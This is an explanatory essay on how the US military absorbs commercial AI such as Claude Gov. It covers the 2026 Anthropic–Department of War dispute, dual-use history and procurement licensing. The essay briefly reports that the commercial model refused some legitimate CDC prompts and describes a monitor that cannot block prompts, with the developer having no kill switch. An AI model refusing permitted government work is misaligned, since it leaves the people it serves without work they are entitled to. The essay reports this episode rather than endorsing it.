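# How militaries absorb commercially developed AI and what that means for developer restraint

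## How a commercial AI model reaches a military user

Armed forces in the United States and elsewhere use artificial intelligence (AI) that private companies developed mainly for civilian customers. A model that drafts emails for an insurance office can also summarize foreign intelligence for an analyst. Absorption means that a military buys a civilian technology, builds it into its systems and comes to depend on it. Developer restraint means the limits an AI developer places on how customers, including governments, may use its models. The two came into conflict in early 2026, when the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, told the AI company Anthropic to drop its last restrictions on military use and Anthropic refused.

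### Models and weights

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can handle many kinds of task, such as translation, coding or summarizing reports, without being developed separately for each. The leading ones are large language models. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit describes them as algorithms "trained on massive datasets to identify patterns and associations in language". A user types a request, called a prompt, and the model produces a reply. A model with access to other software can also search a database, run code, or work through a long task without a person directing each step. Katsas notes that in war, the same ability could let a model identify a target, determine that the conditions for an attack hold, and launch the weapon.

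A model consists mainly of its weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers. The program converts a prompt into numbers, combines these with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training sets the weights. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, compares each prediction with the fragment that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that fragment more probable. Further training, on example answers and on grades for the model's own answers, shapes how the model behaves, including which requests it declines. The weights then stay the same until somebody trains them again.

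A model's weights are a set of files, and anyone who has them and enough suitable chips can run the model without its developer's involvement. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips for months, but a finished copy runs on a small number of servers, which can be kept in a guarded military data center with no internet connection.

Only a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most advanced models. The chips, buildings and electricity cost billions of dollars, and few researchers know how to do the work. Competitors overtake a leading model within months, so companies have to keep spending. They can afford to because they sell the same model to millions of people and firms. A defense ministry that built its own model would have to pay the whole cost itself.

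The Pentagon's direct spending with Anthropic is small compared with the company's total business with federal agencies and defense contractors. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic told the same court that losing all its business with those agencies and contractors would cut its revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 alone. Much of that larger sum is presumably ordinary commercial sales to firms that also hold defense contracts.

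### The path of Claude Gov

Anthropic makes the Claude family of models, including Claude Gov, a version for national security agencies. US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to governments. That date comes from the district court's first order in the case, issued in March 2026 and reproduced on a web forum as *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. The Department has used Claude Gov since March 2025, also through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

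The supply path of a classified product normally stays out of public view. This one became public because Anthropic sued, and in August 2026 Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side disputed. Most of the technical facts rest on sworn statements by Anthropic executives, which the government had the chance to rebut but did not. They are firm enough to decide a case on, but they are still one party's account of systems that few outsiders can inspect.

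The path starts at Anthropic, which trains the model, holds the weights, and tests the model before any military user prompts it. Anthropic reports in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) that these models went through the same safety testing as its others. Claude Gov has different safeguards from the civilian product and can, for example, analyze documents marked Top Secret. To support classified projects, Anthropic needed a Top Secret facility clearance, which the Department's counterintelligence and security agency granted after 18 months of vetting.

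Anthropic also writes the usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model. The version for military work has fewer restrictions than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and certain kinds of intelligence collection. It has always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

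A cloud provider rents out computing power in its own data centers. Anthropic supplies a copy of its model and the provider runs it, which already puts some distance between the maker and the user. On Bedrock, a commercial service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon keeps each maker's models in a separate account that the maker cannot enter. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* adds that the service does not pass prompts or answers to the makers. However, AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting that allows Amazon to keep customers' data and share it with a model's maker, and customers must accept that setting to use certain models.

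According to the court record, Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts on the military's own systems, and once a model is in place the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" that copy. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company made the same argument to the appeals court in Washington in April 2026, saying it has no visibility into a deployed model and no "kill switch". The cloud provider has its own contract with the government or a contractor, and takes part in testing before launch.

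Most analysts use a model through a larger system that the military already has. A company called an integrator builds the model into that system, and Claude's main integrator was Palantir. Claude was running on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The integrator's software adds documents and instructions to the analyst's question and sends everything to the model, so every prompt passes through that software. Whether the integrator's staff may read those prompts depends on their clearances and on the contract.

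The integrator also sits between the Department and Anthropic contractually. The Department signs with Palantir or another prime contractor, which then signs with Anthropic and accepts its usage policy. When Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the government's case against Anthropic in March 2026, he referred to the terms of the company's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". Anthropic's role in deployment ends when it hands the model to the Department or to such a contractor. Anthropic cannot reach the weights after that, but it is less clear who keeps them. Depending on the arrangement, the files may be on machines controlled by the cloud provider, the contractor or the Department.

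**The classified network.** A classified network is a closed system that only people with the right security clearance may use. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which oversees the security of the Pentagon's networks, sorts cloud services into Impact Levels according to the information they may hold. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines all but the highest of the levels that matter here:

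- Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which law or policy requires agencies to protect, including data that directly supports military operations.
- Level 5 covers similar information that needs stronger protection, together with unclassified data from national security systems, such as those for intelligence or the command of forces.
- Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret.
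- Level 7 is, in the words of Breaking Defense, "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", and DISA's guide, which stops at Secret, does not define it.

A Level 6 service must run on equipment separate from everything the provider uses for other customers, and only providers under federal contract may offer one. DISA therefore does not count such a service as commercially available, but it expects the equipment and software to be "an exact or close copy" of what the provider sells to everyone else.

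A cloud service needs two approvals before the military can use it. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) first assesses the particular service, not the company behind it, and grants a provisional authorization for a given impact level. An official from the military customer then accepts the remaining risk and grants an authority to operate. Software that runs on another company's approved cloud still needs its own assessment, so an integrator cannot rely on the cloud provider's approval alone. Claude received approval for Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements covering Levels 6 and 7 with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Anthropic was not among them. These approvals concern information security and do not settle what an analyst may ask the model to do.

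Before each new version of Claude enters service, the Department and outside cloud providers test it on prompts that imitate real work and compare the results with baselines and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, but it responds to the Department's feedback. Anthropic also cannot change a model after deployment, because a deployed Claude model is static and does not receive updates as ordinary software does. Each new version is a newly trained model that replaces the old one after another round of tests, when the Department decides.

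At the end of the path, an analyst uses the integrator's tool to ask the model questions. The analyst has no agreement with Anthropic and must follow the Department's orders and the law. Claude Gov contains a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. If an analyst violated the usage policy, Anthropic would have no direct way to find out. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accordingly called the policy "a purely contractual limit".

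The effects of a developer's training do reach the military analyst, because they are stored in the model's weights, which are passed along at every step of delivery. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit gave great weight to this in September 2026, when it upheld the Department's exclusion of Anthropic under a different statute from the one before Judge Lin. Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin describes one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic then worked with its partners to fix the problem. Because the CDC was using the commercial model, the episode is weak evidence about how Claude Gov behaves, but it does show that a model can refuse a government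 user without anyone at the company intervening.

### Whose decision prevails

In 2026 the Department held that if a model's maker forbids a use the military wants, the Department's decision must prevail. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the Department, and he insisted on a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". On this view, the law and elected leaders set the limits on the armed forces, and a commander cannot plan around a supplier's terms whose meaning may be disputed during an operation. The appeals court treated the concern about disputed terms as real, finding that a recent disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms covered an overseas operation had left the Department unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

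Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the Department makes military decisions and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that a model's maker knows best where it fails, that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that existing surveillance law was written without anticipating what AI makes possible. In its February 2026 statement, Anthropic accepted that choosing contractors was "the Department's prerogative" and offered to help with the move to another supplier.

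In the March order, *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Judge Lin called the matter a public policy question that was not for her court to answer. She observed that everyone agreed the Department may stop using Claude and find a vendor who accepts its terms. The appeals court's ruling is not final either. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as open in November.

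Either the military or the developer can end the relationship, but both face practical obstacles. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing a model on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Anthropic can decline to supply the next model, but it has no technical means of taking back the one it has already delivered.

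## Dual use and the reversed flow of technology

Anthropic built Claude for civilian customers and then adapted it for national security agencies. In the early Cold War, the armed forces were usually the first to buy advanced electronics, when the technology was still new and expensive, and civilian buyers came later. That order changed during the 1960s and 1970s, and the Pentagon lost much of its power to tell suppliers what to make and on what terms.

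### What the words mean

Dual-use technology has both military and civilian uses. *Dual Use Technology* (Bailey, 1993) compared the definitions then in use, including one that Congress adopted in 1992 for products, services and processes "capable of meeting requirements for military and non-military application". This definition depends on what a technology can do, not on who paid for it or who had it first.

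Spin-off is military technology passing into civilian use, and spin-on is civilian technology passing into military use. In *Dual Use Technologies*, a lecture to Japanese engineers, former IBM chief scientist Lewis Branscomb (1990) applied both words only to finished objects. For deeper exchanges, he used "technology transfer" when the tools and processes for making things cross over, "technology sharing" when one team of engineers develops them for both markets, and "diffusion" for the spread of public science. By that scheme, an army that buys a finished AI model has received an object but not the ability to make the next one.

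A general-purpose technology, such as the computer chip, is useful across most of the economy, and improvements in it improve many other products. A technology can be dual-use without being general-purpose. A rocket engine, for example, can launch either a warhead or a weather satellite but has few other applications. Its maker can control military use by choosing its buyers, but the maker of a general-purpose model sells one product for thousands of tasks and has to base its limits on what each user does with it.

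A civilian product that came out of military work is a spin-off, but that history does not make it dual-use. The microwave oven, for example, came from Raytheon, a defense contractor, where an engineer who worked on magnetrons, the tubes that power radar, wondered what else their heat could do. People buy the oven for cooking. Raytheon needed about 15 years and a merger with a refrigerator maker to earn a commercial profit from it. In *America's Emerging Technology Policy*, Branscomb (1991) concluded that spin-off had never been automatic or free, although US policy had long assumed it was both.

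### Integrated circuits

In 1958, with little military money, Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments invented the integrated circuit, which combines many transistors on a single chip. Mowery (2011) explains in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* that the prospect of big military orders nonetheless worked much like a prize, and the company spent its own funds to meet military requirements. Robert Noyce, an executive at the rival firm Fairchild, described the same effect on a larger scale, estimating in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that an initial $2 million of government money had led to about $100 million of research spending.

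Two government decisions then took the chips into mass production, according to FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018). In 1962 NASA chose Fairchild's circuits for the prototype of the Apollo guidance computer, and soon afterwards the Air Force chose integrated circuits to guide its Minuteman II missile. Fairchild shipped about 100,000 devices for Apollo in 1964 alone. The yearly figures in History of Computer Communications can be split between the government and everyone else:

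| Year | Bought by the federal government ($ million) | Bought by others ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Federal purchases grew almost thirtyfold from 1962 to 1968, but the government went from being the only customer to buying less than half of the total, because other buyers' purchases rose from nothing to $197 million. Exactly how the government's share fell is uncertain, because Mowery reproduces a series with the same $79 million total for 1965 but a government share of only 55 percent. In that series, the share falls to 20 percent in 1974 and 10 percent in 1978. "Government" here includes NASA and other civilian agencies, so the Pentagon's share was smaller.

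Military demand helped bring about this reversal. Each doubling of the total number of chips ever made cut production costs by 20 to 30 percent; at 25 percent, five doublings bring the cost of a chip below a quarter of where it started. Government orders paid for the early doublings, until chips were cheap enough for office computers and factory equipment, and commercial orders paid for the later ones. Branscomb saw this as a life cycle in which a technology first sells in small volumes at high prices because it offers some new function, which suits a military buyer. As the technology matures, it sells in large volumes and improves in small, frequent steps, and by then the military is taking most of its technology from the civilian side.

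### Who pays for research

National spending on research and development (R&D) followed a similar course. Sargent and Gallo (2021), in *The Global Research and Development Landscape*, a study for Congress, put the federal government's share of US R&D funding at 65 percent in 1960, with a peak of 67 percent in 1964. By 2019 it had fallen to 21 percent, while the share of business had risen from 33 to 71 percent. The latest official estimates are for 2024. In NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, from the government's statistics center for science and engineering, business accounts for $592 billion of a $792 billion total, or about 75 percent, and the federal government for $148 billion, or about 19 percent. (These amounts are in 2017 prices.)

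The federal share fell to 19 percent because business funding grew far faster than federal funding, which itself nearly doubled in the same constant prices, from $78 billion in 1964 to $148 billion in 2024. As a share of gross domestic product, federal R&D fell from 1.86 percent to 0.63 percent over the same period, according to NCSES. US defense R&D fell even more sharply as a share of the world's R&D, from 36 percent in 1960 to 3.1 percent in 2019 by Sargent and Gallo's calculation, mainly because other countries' spending grew so quickly.

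These totals combine drugs, cars and software, and the balance between government and industry funding differs by field. The Pentagon is still the dominant federal funder of engineering research, as War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026) points out, and defense still takes about half of federal R&D money. In AI, by contrast, industry pays for most development and aims it at civilian uses, whereas earlier military technologies depended on federal funds (Bowne 2023, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*).

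### *Beyond Spinoff* and its critics

The best-known account of the reversal is *Beyond Spinoff* (1992), by John Alic, Lewis Branscomb, Harvey Brooks, Ashton Carter and Gerald Epstein. Carter later became secretary of defense and set up a Pentagon office to bring in commercial technology.

The book argued that the Pentagon had often promoted broad technologies on purpose, whereas the usual account treated civilian benefits as a lucky by-product of weapons research. In a passage quoted in The American Prospect's review, the book said the Pentagon "financed rapid movement down the learning curve until commercial markets took over". Defense spending had dominated semiconductors, computers, jet aircraft and communication satellites in their early years. By 1992, though, commercial companies competed through constant small improvements to existing products, and the Pentagon's contracting rules,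 secrecy and cost-based pricing kept it away from these companies. Companies that served both markets usually ran their military business in separate divisions, with their own staff, factories and accounts. The book called for the government to lower these barriers and to direct military purchasing and research toward technologies with both military and civilian uses.

Other scholars were more critical of the military's record. Ann Markusen and Joel Yudken, in a book of the same year, argued that the aerospace, communications and electronics industries had grown up behind a "wall of separation" from civilian markets, and that missiles and electronic warfare equipment had produced little of civilian use. They wanted civilian agencies to run technology policy. Seymour Melman had argued since the 1960s that military work drained capital and engineers from the rest of industry. The American Prospect's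 reviewers thought these critics had a strong case about regions that came to depend on defense money but had overstated the damage to the economy as a whole. This dispute over whether military spending helped civilian industry does not affect the finding that the flow of technology had reversed.

Kelley and Watkins (1998), in *Are Defense and Non-Defense Manufacturing Practices All That Different?*, challenged the view that companies keep defense and commercial work in separate divisions. They used a 1991 survey of 973 plants in industries that rely on precision machining. Almost half did some defense work, and most of those made military and commercial goods in the same building, on the same machines and with the same workers. Nearly two thirds of the plants with defense sales were purely subcontractors, which studies of the big contractors had missed. The survey is good evidence against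 a general separation between the two sectors. But it left out electronics, computers and communications equipment, the industries closest to AI, and Kelley and Watkins declined to speculate about them.

Later data suggest that the separation between major weapons makers and the commercial economy is fairly new. DefenseScoop's *Data highlights US defense industry's modern separation from the broader economy* covers a study by Greg Allen and Doug Berenson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who examined spending on major weapons programs from 1977 to 2024. They found that commercial companies had stopped selling to the Pentagon, and that the companies still selling to it had largely left commercial markets. If so, the Pentagon's usual contractors became less able to supply civilian technology just as the Pentagon came to need more of it.

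The Pentagon had by then accepted that dependence as policy. William Perry, secretary of defense in the mid-1990s, said that electronics, semiconductors and software had commercial equivalents, so the department did not need "a defense-unique capability in those areas". The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies placed his statement at the start of its study of dual use.

### GPS: both directions in one system

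The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a network of US military satellites that broadcast timed signals, which a receiver uses to work out its position. One signal is encrypted for military users, and the other is open to anyone. Until 2000 the Pentagon deliberately made the open signal less accurate by adding noise to the satellites' clock signals, a practice it called Selective Availability. This raised the error of an ordinary receiver from about 20 meters to about 100, according to Spirent's *Selective Availability a Bad Memory for GPS Developers and Users*.

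American troops in the Gulf War were in a desert with few landmarks and had too few military GPS receivers. The Pentagon bought more than 10,000 small commercial receivers from Trimble Navigation and other makers, according to the National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995). Some soldiers brought their own or had their families send them. These receivers used the open signal, which the Pentagon deliberately made less accurate, through a feature called Selective Availability, in case an enemy used it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War* explains that the Pentagon turned the feature off so that its troops could get full use out of the receivers. It was off from August 1990 until July 1991.

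The need for civilian receivers suspended Selective Availability for only about a year. The permanent change came nine years later, and commercial interests had much to do with it. In 1995 the National Academies recommended that the government stop degrading the signal at once and give up the option of doing so after three years. RAND's *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System*, which the White House had requested, called for a clear promise of stable civilian service. Scott Pace, who wrote it, warned that users in Japan and Europe were considering rival systems. Los Angeles Times' *Military Satellite System Vital to U.S. Economy, Study Says* reported a forecast of a $9 billion US industry by the end of the decade. President Clinton ended Selective Availability in May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved from within 100 meters to within 12. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons*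 (2000) still expected the military to resume degrading the signal over a war zone if necessary.

GPS shows that a single system can involve both "spin-off" and "spin-on." Civilians began using the military's satellites, and their demand made possible cheap commercial receivers, which the Pentagon then bought. The Pentagon kept control of the satellites and could change the signal for every user on earth. Anthropic has no comparable control over a copy of Claude already on a military network.

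### What a minority customer loses

When the military bought most of the chips, it could set their design. By the 1970s, chips built to military specifications could survive more heat and vibration than commercial ones but often lagged behind them in performance. In 1980 the Pentagon tried to close the gap with a program to develop very fast chips. The program was supposed to take six years and cost a little over $200 million, but it took ten years and cost nearly $900 million. Mowery judges that it missed its objectives and takes this as proof that the government had little influence left. Branscomb was kinder, arguing that the program's real purpose was to get the armed services to use more advanced chips than they were used to, though this still implies that the military was behind the market.

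The military often saved money by giving up control over price. Branscomb estimated that a computer developed for the military might cost ten times as much as its commercial equivalent. Raytheon's toughened version of the VAX, a commercial computer, cost only about 30 percent more than the original, but it sold poorly because the services were slow to accept commercial products. Timing was harder to reconcile, because a military system could take 10 or 15 years to get from research to installation, while commercial companies released new products to suit their other customers.

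The military also lost its power to set contract terms. In the 1960s it would not rely on a chip that only one company could make, so it required each supplier to arrange a "second source", another US firm that produced an identical part. To comply, companies gave their competitors designs and enough manufacturing knowledge to copy the product. The equivalent today would be to make Anthropic teach OpenAI how to build Claude. A customer that accounts for most of a company's sales can ask for this, but one that accounts for a small fraction of them will usually be offered the standard contract, which in AI includes a usage policy.

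An early customer can have more influence than its share of sales suggests when the rest of the market is only a forecast. When IBM was deciding in the 1950s whether to put its 650 computer into full-scale development, it forecast sales of 250 machines, including 50 to the federal government. Those expected federal purchases affected the decision, and IBM went on to sell 1,800 machines. The leading AI companies, by contrast, already had millions of paying customers when the Pentagon came to them.

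### The $200 million agreements in proportion

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each allowed it to spend up to $200 million but did not commit it to spending that much. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, so spending spread evenly would be at most $100 million a year. The table compares that amount with figures for three of the suppliers: the 2025 results reported by Alphabet (Google's parent company), OpenAI's approximate 2025 sales, and the annualized figure Anthropic announced in February 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon.

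| Yearly figure | Amount | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, revenue | $403 billion | 0.025% |
| Alphabet, capital spending | $91 billion | 0.11% |
| OpenAI, revenue | about $13 billion | 0.8% |
| Anthropic, annualized revenue | $14 billion | 0.7% |

Alphabet's capital spending, most of it on servers and data centers, came to about $250 million a day, so it spent an amount equal to the $200 million ceiling in about 19 hours. Capital spending is a poor measure for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rented most of their computing power in 2025 instead of building it. Anthropic's annualized figure is its recent sales scaled up to a full year, and those sales were rising fast, so the Pentagon's share of them was falling. The ceiling mattered more to xAI, whose sales were much smaller.

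For comparison, Branscomb reported in 1990 that IBM earned 2.7 percent of its revenue from the division that did its federal contract work. He thought it unreasonable to imagine that the heads of such companies spent much time thinking about how military technology could help their commercial business. All three suppliers in the table are well below IBM's figure.

But the Pentagon's financial influence extends beyond its direct purchases. Anthropic told the district court that it stood to lose billions of dollars in 2026 if federal agencies and defense contractors all dropped it. That is at least twenty times the most it could expect in a year from its agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic could do without the Pentagon's own orders far more easily than without those of the many companies that also sell to the Pentagon.

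## Commercial items and procurement reform

By the 1980s the Pentagon was a minor customer for electronics, but it still bought as if it were its suppliers' only customer. Officials described what they wanted in military specifications, often down to the materials and test methods, and paid a contractor to develop and make it. The contractor opened its accounts to auditors and often gave the government rights in the design. A company that already had a product, a price list and thousands of other customers had little reason to accept such terms. Between 1986 and 1996 a presidential commission, a defense secretary and Congress changed the system so that the armed forces could buy such a company's product much as a bank or a hospital would, under the maker's license.

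### From specifications to products

President Reagan appointed the Packard Commission in 1985, after newspapers reported that the services were paying very high prices for hammers and toilet seats. David Packard, co-founder of the computer company Hewlett-Packard and a former deputy secretary of defense, chaired it. In 1986 the commission recommended that the Pentagon buy components and systems off the shelf and develop its own only when existing products were clearly inadequate. Congress wrote a preference for existing products into law the same year. Most other procurement rules stayed in place, so companies selling finished products still faced government accounting standards and audits.

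William Perry, who had sat on the commission, became secretary of defense in February 1994. That June he signed a memo requiring program managers to describe the performance they needed or use a civilian industry standard. They now needed a waiver to use a military specification. Perry could change what the Pentagon asked for by memo, but not the accounting and audit requirements, which were set by statute.

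Congress changed the rules for buying commercial items with the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of October 1994. The act required agencies to research the market before settling their requirements, and to prefer commercial items where these would meet their needs. It also exempted commercial purchases from a number of laws that applied to other contracts. Regulators put the new system into Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing, which the Pentagon extends with its own supplement, the DFARS.

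The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 took procurement reform further by repealing a 1965 law that had given one civilian agency control over all federal computer purchases. It also exempted sellers of commercial items from supplying certified cost or pricing data, a sworn account of the facts behind a price, even when they faced no competitor. The theory was that a public market had already tested the price. Software companies had particular reason to welcome the exemption because they spend heavily on the first copy of a product and almost nothing on each later one, so an auditor would find very little cost behind a single copy.

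### What counts as a commercial item

The 1994 act defined "commercial item" in a single list. Congress split the term into "commercial product" and "commercial service" in its defense act for fiscal 2019, a change that the Pentagon's rule in the Federal Register carried into the defense supplement. A commercial product is one "of a type customarily used by the general public", or by private organizations, for purposes other than governmental ones. The seller must also have sold, leased or licensed it to the general public, or offered to. The law then extends the category to several near relatives:

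- a new version of such a product that is not yet on the market but will be in time for delivery;
- a product with modifications that commercial customers commonly get, or with minor ones for the government that do not significantly alter its civilian function;
- a combination of such products that sellers customarily offer together;
- an existing product that a company developed entirely at its own expense and has sold competitively, in substantial quantities, to several state, local or foreign governments.

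A commercial service must be of a type that companies sell competitively and in substantial quantities, at established catalog or market prices.

Two phrases in the definition make the category wide. "Of a type" means that an item can qualify without being in civilian use if similar items are, and "offered" means that nobody needs to have bought one. The Air Force interpreted these phrases broadly when it bought the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, as a commercial item. It justified this partly by the plane's similarity to a civilian version that Lockheed Martin had offered but not sold. The Pentagon's inspector general rejected that justification in 2004. When regulators revised the definition in 2021, a commenter objected in the Federal Register that their layout of the first test did not match the structure of the statute, but the regulators kept their layout.

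Ordinary Claude easily passes the commercial-item test because Anthropic sells it to the public. Claude Gov is a harder case because only government agencies can get it, so it has to qualify as a modified version of a commercial product. It helps that the extra training costs little compared with the original model, but one could argue that different safeguards change what the product is for. The Pentagon's definition of software also creates some uncertainty, since it covers programs, source code and algorithms but excludes databases, and a model's weights resemble a database because they are only numbers. Most lawyers would presumably treat the weights as part of the software, though the definition was almost certainly written without them in mind.

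Palantir's suit against the Army tested what the preference for commercial items requires agencies to do. The Army had a system for combining intelligence from many sources, but some units in Afghanistan had found it slow and asked for Palantir's software instead. In December 2015 the Army invited bids from companies to develop the next version. Palantir already had a product, Gotham, which it also licensed to banks, and did not want to develop a new one. It sued in June 2016, arguing that the Army had shut out commercial items.

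The Court of Federal Claims agreed that October, and the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the decision in September 2018. The Army had asked companies for information three times, and Palantir and others had replied that existing products could do much of the work. The Army then concluded that it needed a development contract, without explaining why those products, or modified versions of them, would not meet its needs. The judges found this arbitrary and barred the Army from awarding the contract until it had properly determined whether such products would meet its needs.

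The law requires an agency to check whether commercial products could meet its needs and to give reasons for its conclusion. The courts did not rule that Gotham met the Army's needs or order anyone to buy it. The ruling was still enough to give Palantir a chance to compete. In March 2018 the Army chose Palantir and Raytheon to compete for work worth up to $876 million, and Palantir won the first order a year later.

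Few companies can sue as Palantir did. Percipient.ai, which makes image-analysis software, sued, alleging that a contractor for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was developing software that Percipient already sold. In August 2025 the full Federal Circuit held that Percipient had no right to sue because it could not have bid for the main contract. A company that hopes to sell one component therefore usually cannot enforce the preference for commercial products, though a large supplier such as Palantir can.

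### The license that comes with the product

The rule that matters most for developer restraint requires agencies to buy commercial software "under licenses customarily provided to the public", as long as those licenses are consistent with federal law and otherwise meet the government's needs. Officials generally may not require a seller to give the government rights to use or modify the software unless both sides agree. Lawyers know the rule as FAR 12.212, its number for three decades, but the rewritten regulation, *FAR Overhaul*, has moved it to 12.107.

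The Pentagon's version is in section 227.7202 of its supplement, which now has two texts. The codified text, DFARS's *227.7202-3 Rights in commercial computer software or commercial computer software documentation*, gives the government "only the rights specified in the license". Since February 2026, contracting officers have had to use a shorter text from DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*. A class deviation is an order to depart from the codified regulation across a whole category of contracts. The new text drops the word "only", but this probably changes little. The public license is still the default, except when it conflicts with procurement law or does not satisfy users' needs, and an officer who wants more rights must still negotiate for them and list them in the contract.

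This rule was written in the 1990s with copies, numbers of users and access to source code in mind, but it does not distinguish license conditions about copies from conditions about purposes. Consumer software licenses have restricted purposes for years. Apple's iTunes license, for instance, forbids customers to use the program in developing nuclear weapons, and defense ministries do not seem to have objected. An AI developer's usage policy is likewise part of its customary terms, so it becomes part of a government contract unless the parties agree to remove it. When the military uses a model over a network without receiving a copy, the purchase looks more like a commercial service, and the developer's terms apply through the broader principle that such contracts should follow customary commercial practice.

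The rule's exception for federal law is narrow. It usually applies to clauses in which the customer promises to cover the seller's legal losses, because an official may not commit money that Congress has not approved. A ban on using a model in autonomous weapons does not make any official break the law, so the exception does not apply to it.

The exception for needs gives the government a much better argument. Congress adopted commercial terms to make buying easier, not to give software companies a say in military operations. If a license forbids something that a commander may lawfully have to do, it does not satisfy the user's needs, and the default no longer applies. A developer can answer that losing the default only sends the two sides to negotiate, because the same rules stop officials from requiring a seller to give up rights. Either side can refuse the deal, but neither can rewrite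 the license alone. The Pentagon's AI memo of January 2026 made "any lawful use" terms a standard demand in AI contracts, but the seller still had to agree to them.

In August 2025 the Pentagon published a strategy advising contracting officers on how to secure the rights to use, maintain and upgrade AI systems, on the assumption that they would negotiate for those rights. In *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, an analysis for business lawyers, Trope calls the strategy coherent and argues that the Pentagon undid it within months through threats and punitive measures against Anthropic.

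A license also binds the military less than it binds a private customer. The Navy bought a limited number of licenses for 3D-graphics software from a German company, Bitmanagement, and installed the program on more than 400,000 computers. The Federal Circuit held in 2021 that this infringed the company's copyright, because the Navy had not tracked use as it had agreed to. Bitmanagement asked for about $155 million and received $154,400. It could not have obtained a court order to stop the Navy's use, because Congress allows only money damages when the federal government infringes a copyright. Trope points out that the standard disputes clause also requires contractors to keep performing while a dispute is pending, which commercial contracts seldom do.

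In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts open to the whole government, tried to reverse the default for AI. The terms of GSA's schedule contracts matter to the military too, because the Pentagon's license rule does not cover software it buys through them. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause published in March, would have been mandatory in the agency's AI contracts. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), the clause would have given agencies an irrevocable license for the length of the contract "for any lawful Government purpose", regardless of the commercial license's terms. It would have applied both to companies that make AI models and to contractors that use another company's model.

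Industry asked for more time to comment, and GSA left the clause out of its next contract update. In June it published a new draft that pulled back from the sweeping license, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The change shows how much resistance the license met, but it did not affect what the Pentagon could ask for in its own contracts.

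### Agreements outside the rulebook

The Pentagon can also use an other transaction agreement, a contract that falls outside the FAR and the DFARS, so the two sides negotiate payment, audits, intellectual property and permitted uses. Congress authorized these agreements for NASA in 1958, extended the authority to the Pentagon's research agency in 1989 and to military prototypes in 1993, and made the prototype authority permanent in 2015.

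A prototype agreement must meet one of several conditions. The most common is that a "nontraditional" contractor takes a significant part. The term covers any company that has not, in the past year, held a defense contract subject to the full federal cost accounting standards, so it can include some very large ones. If the Pentagon chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, it may award the company a production contract without another competition. A small experiment can therefore become a large purchase that rivals had no chance to bid for, which appeals to software companies but creates a risk for everyone else.

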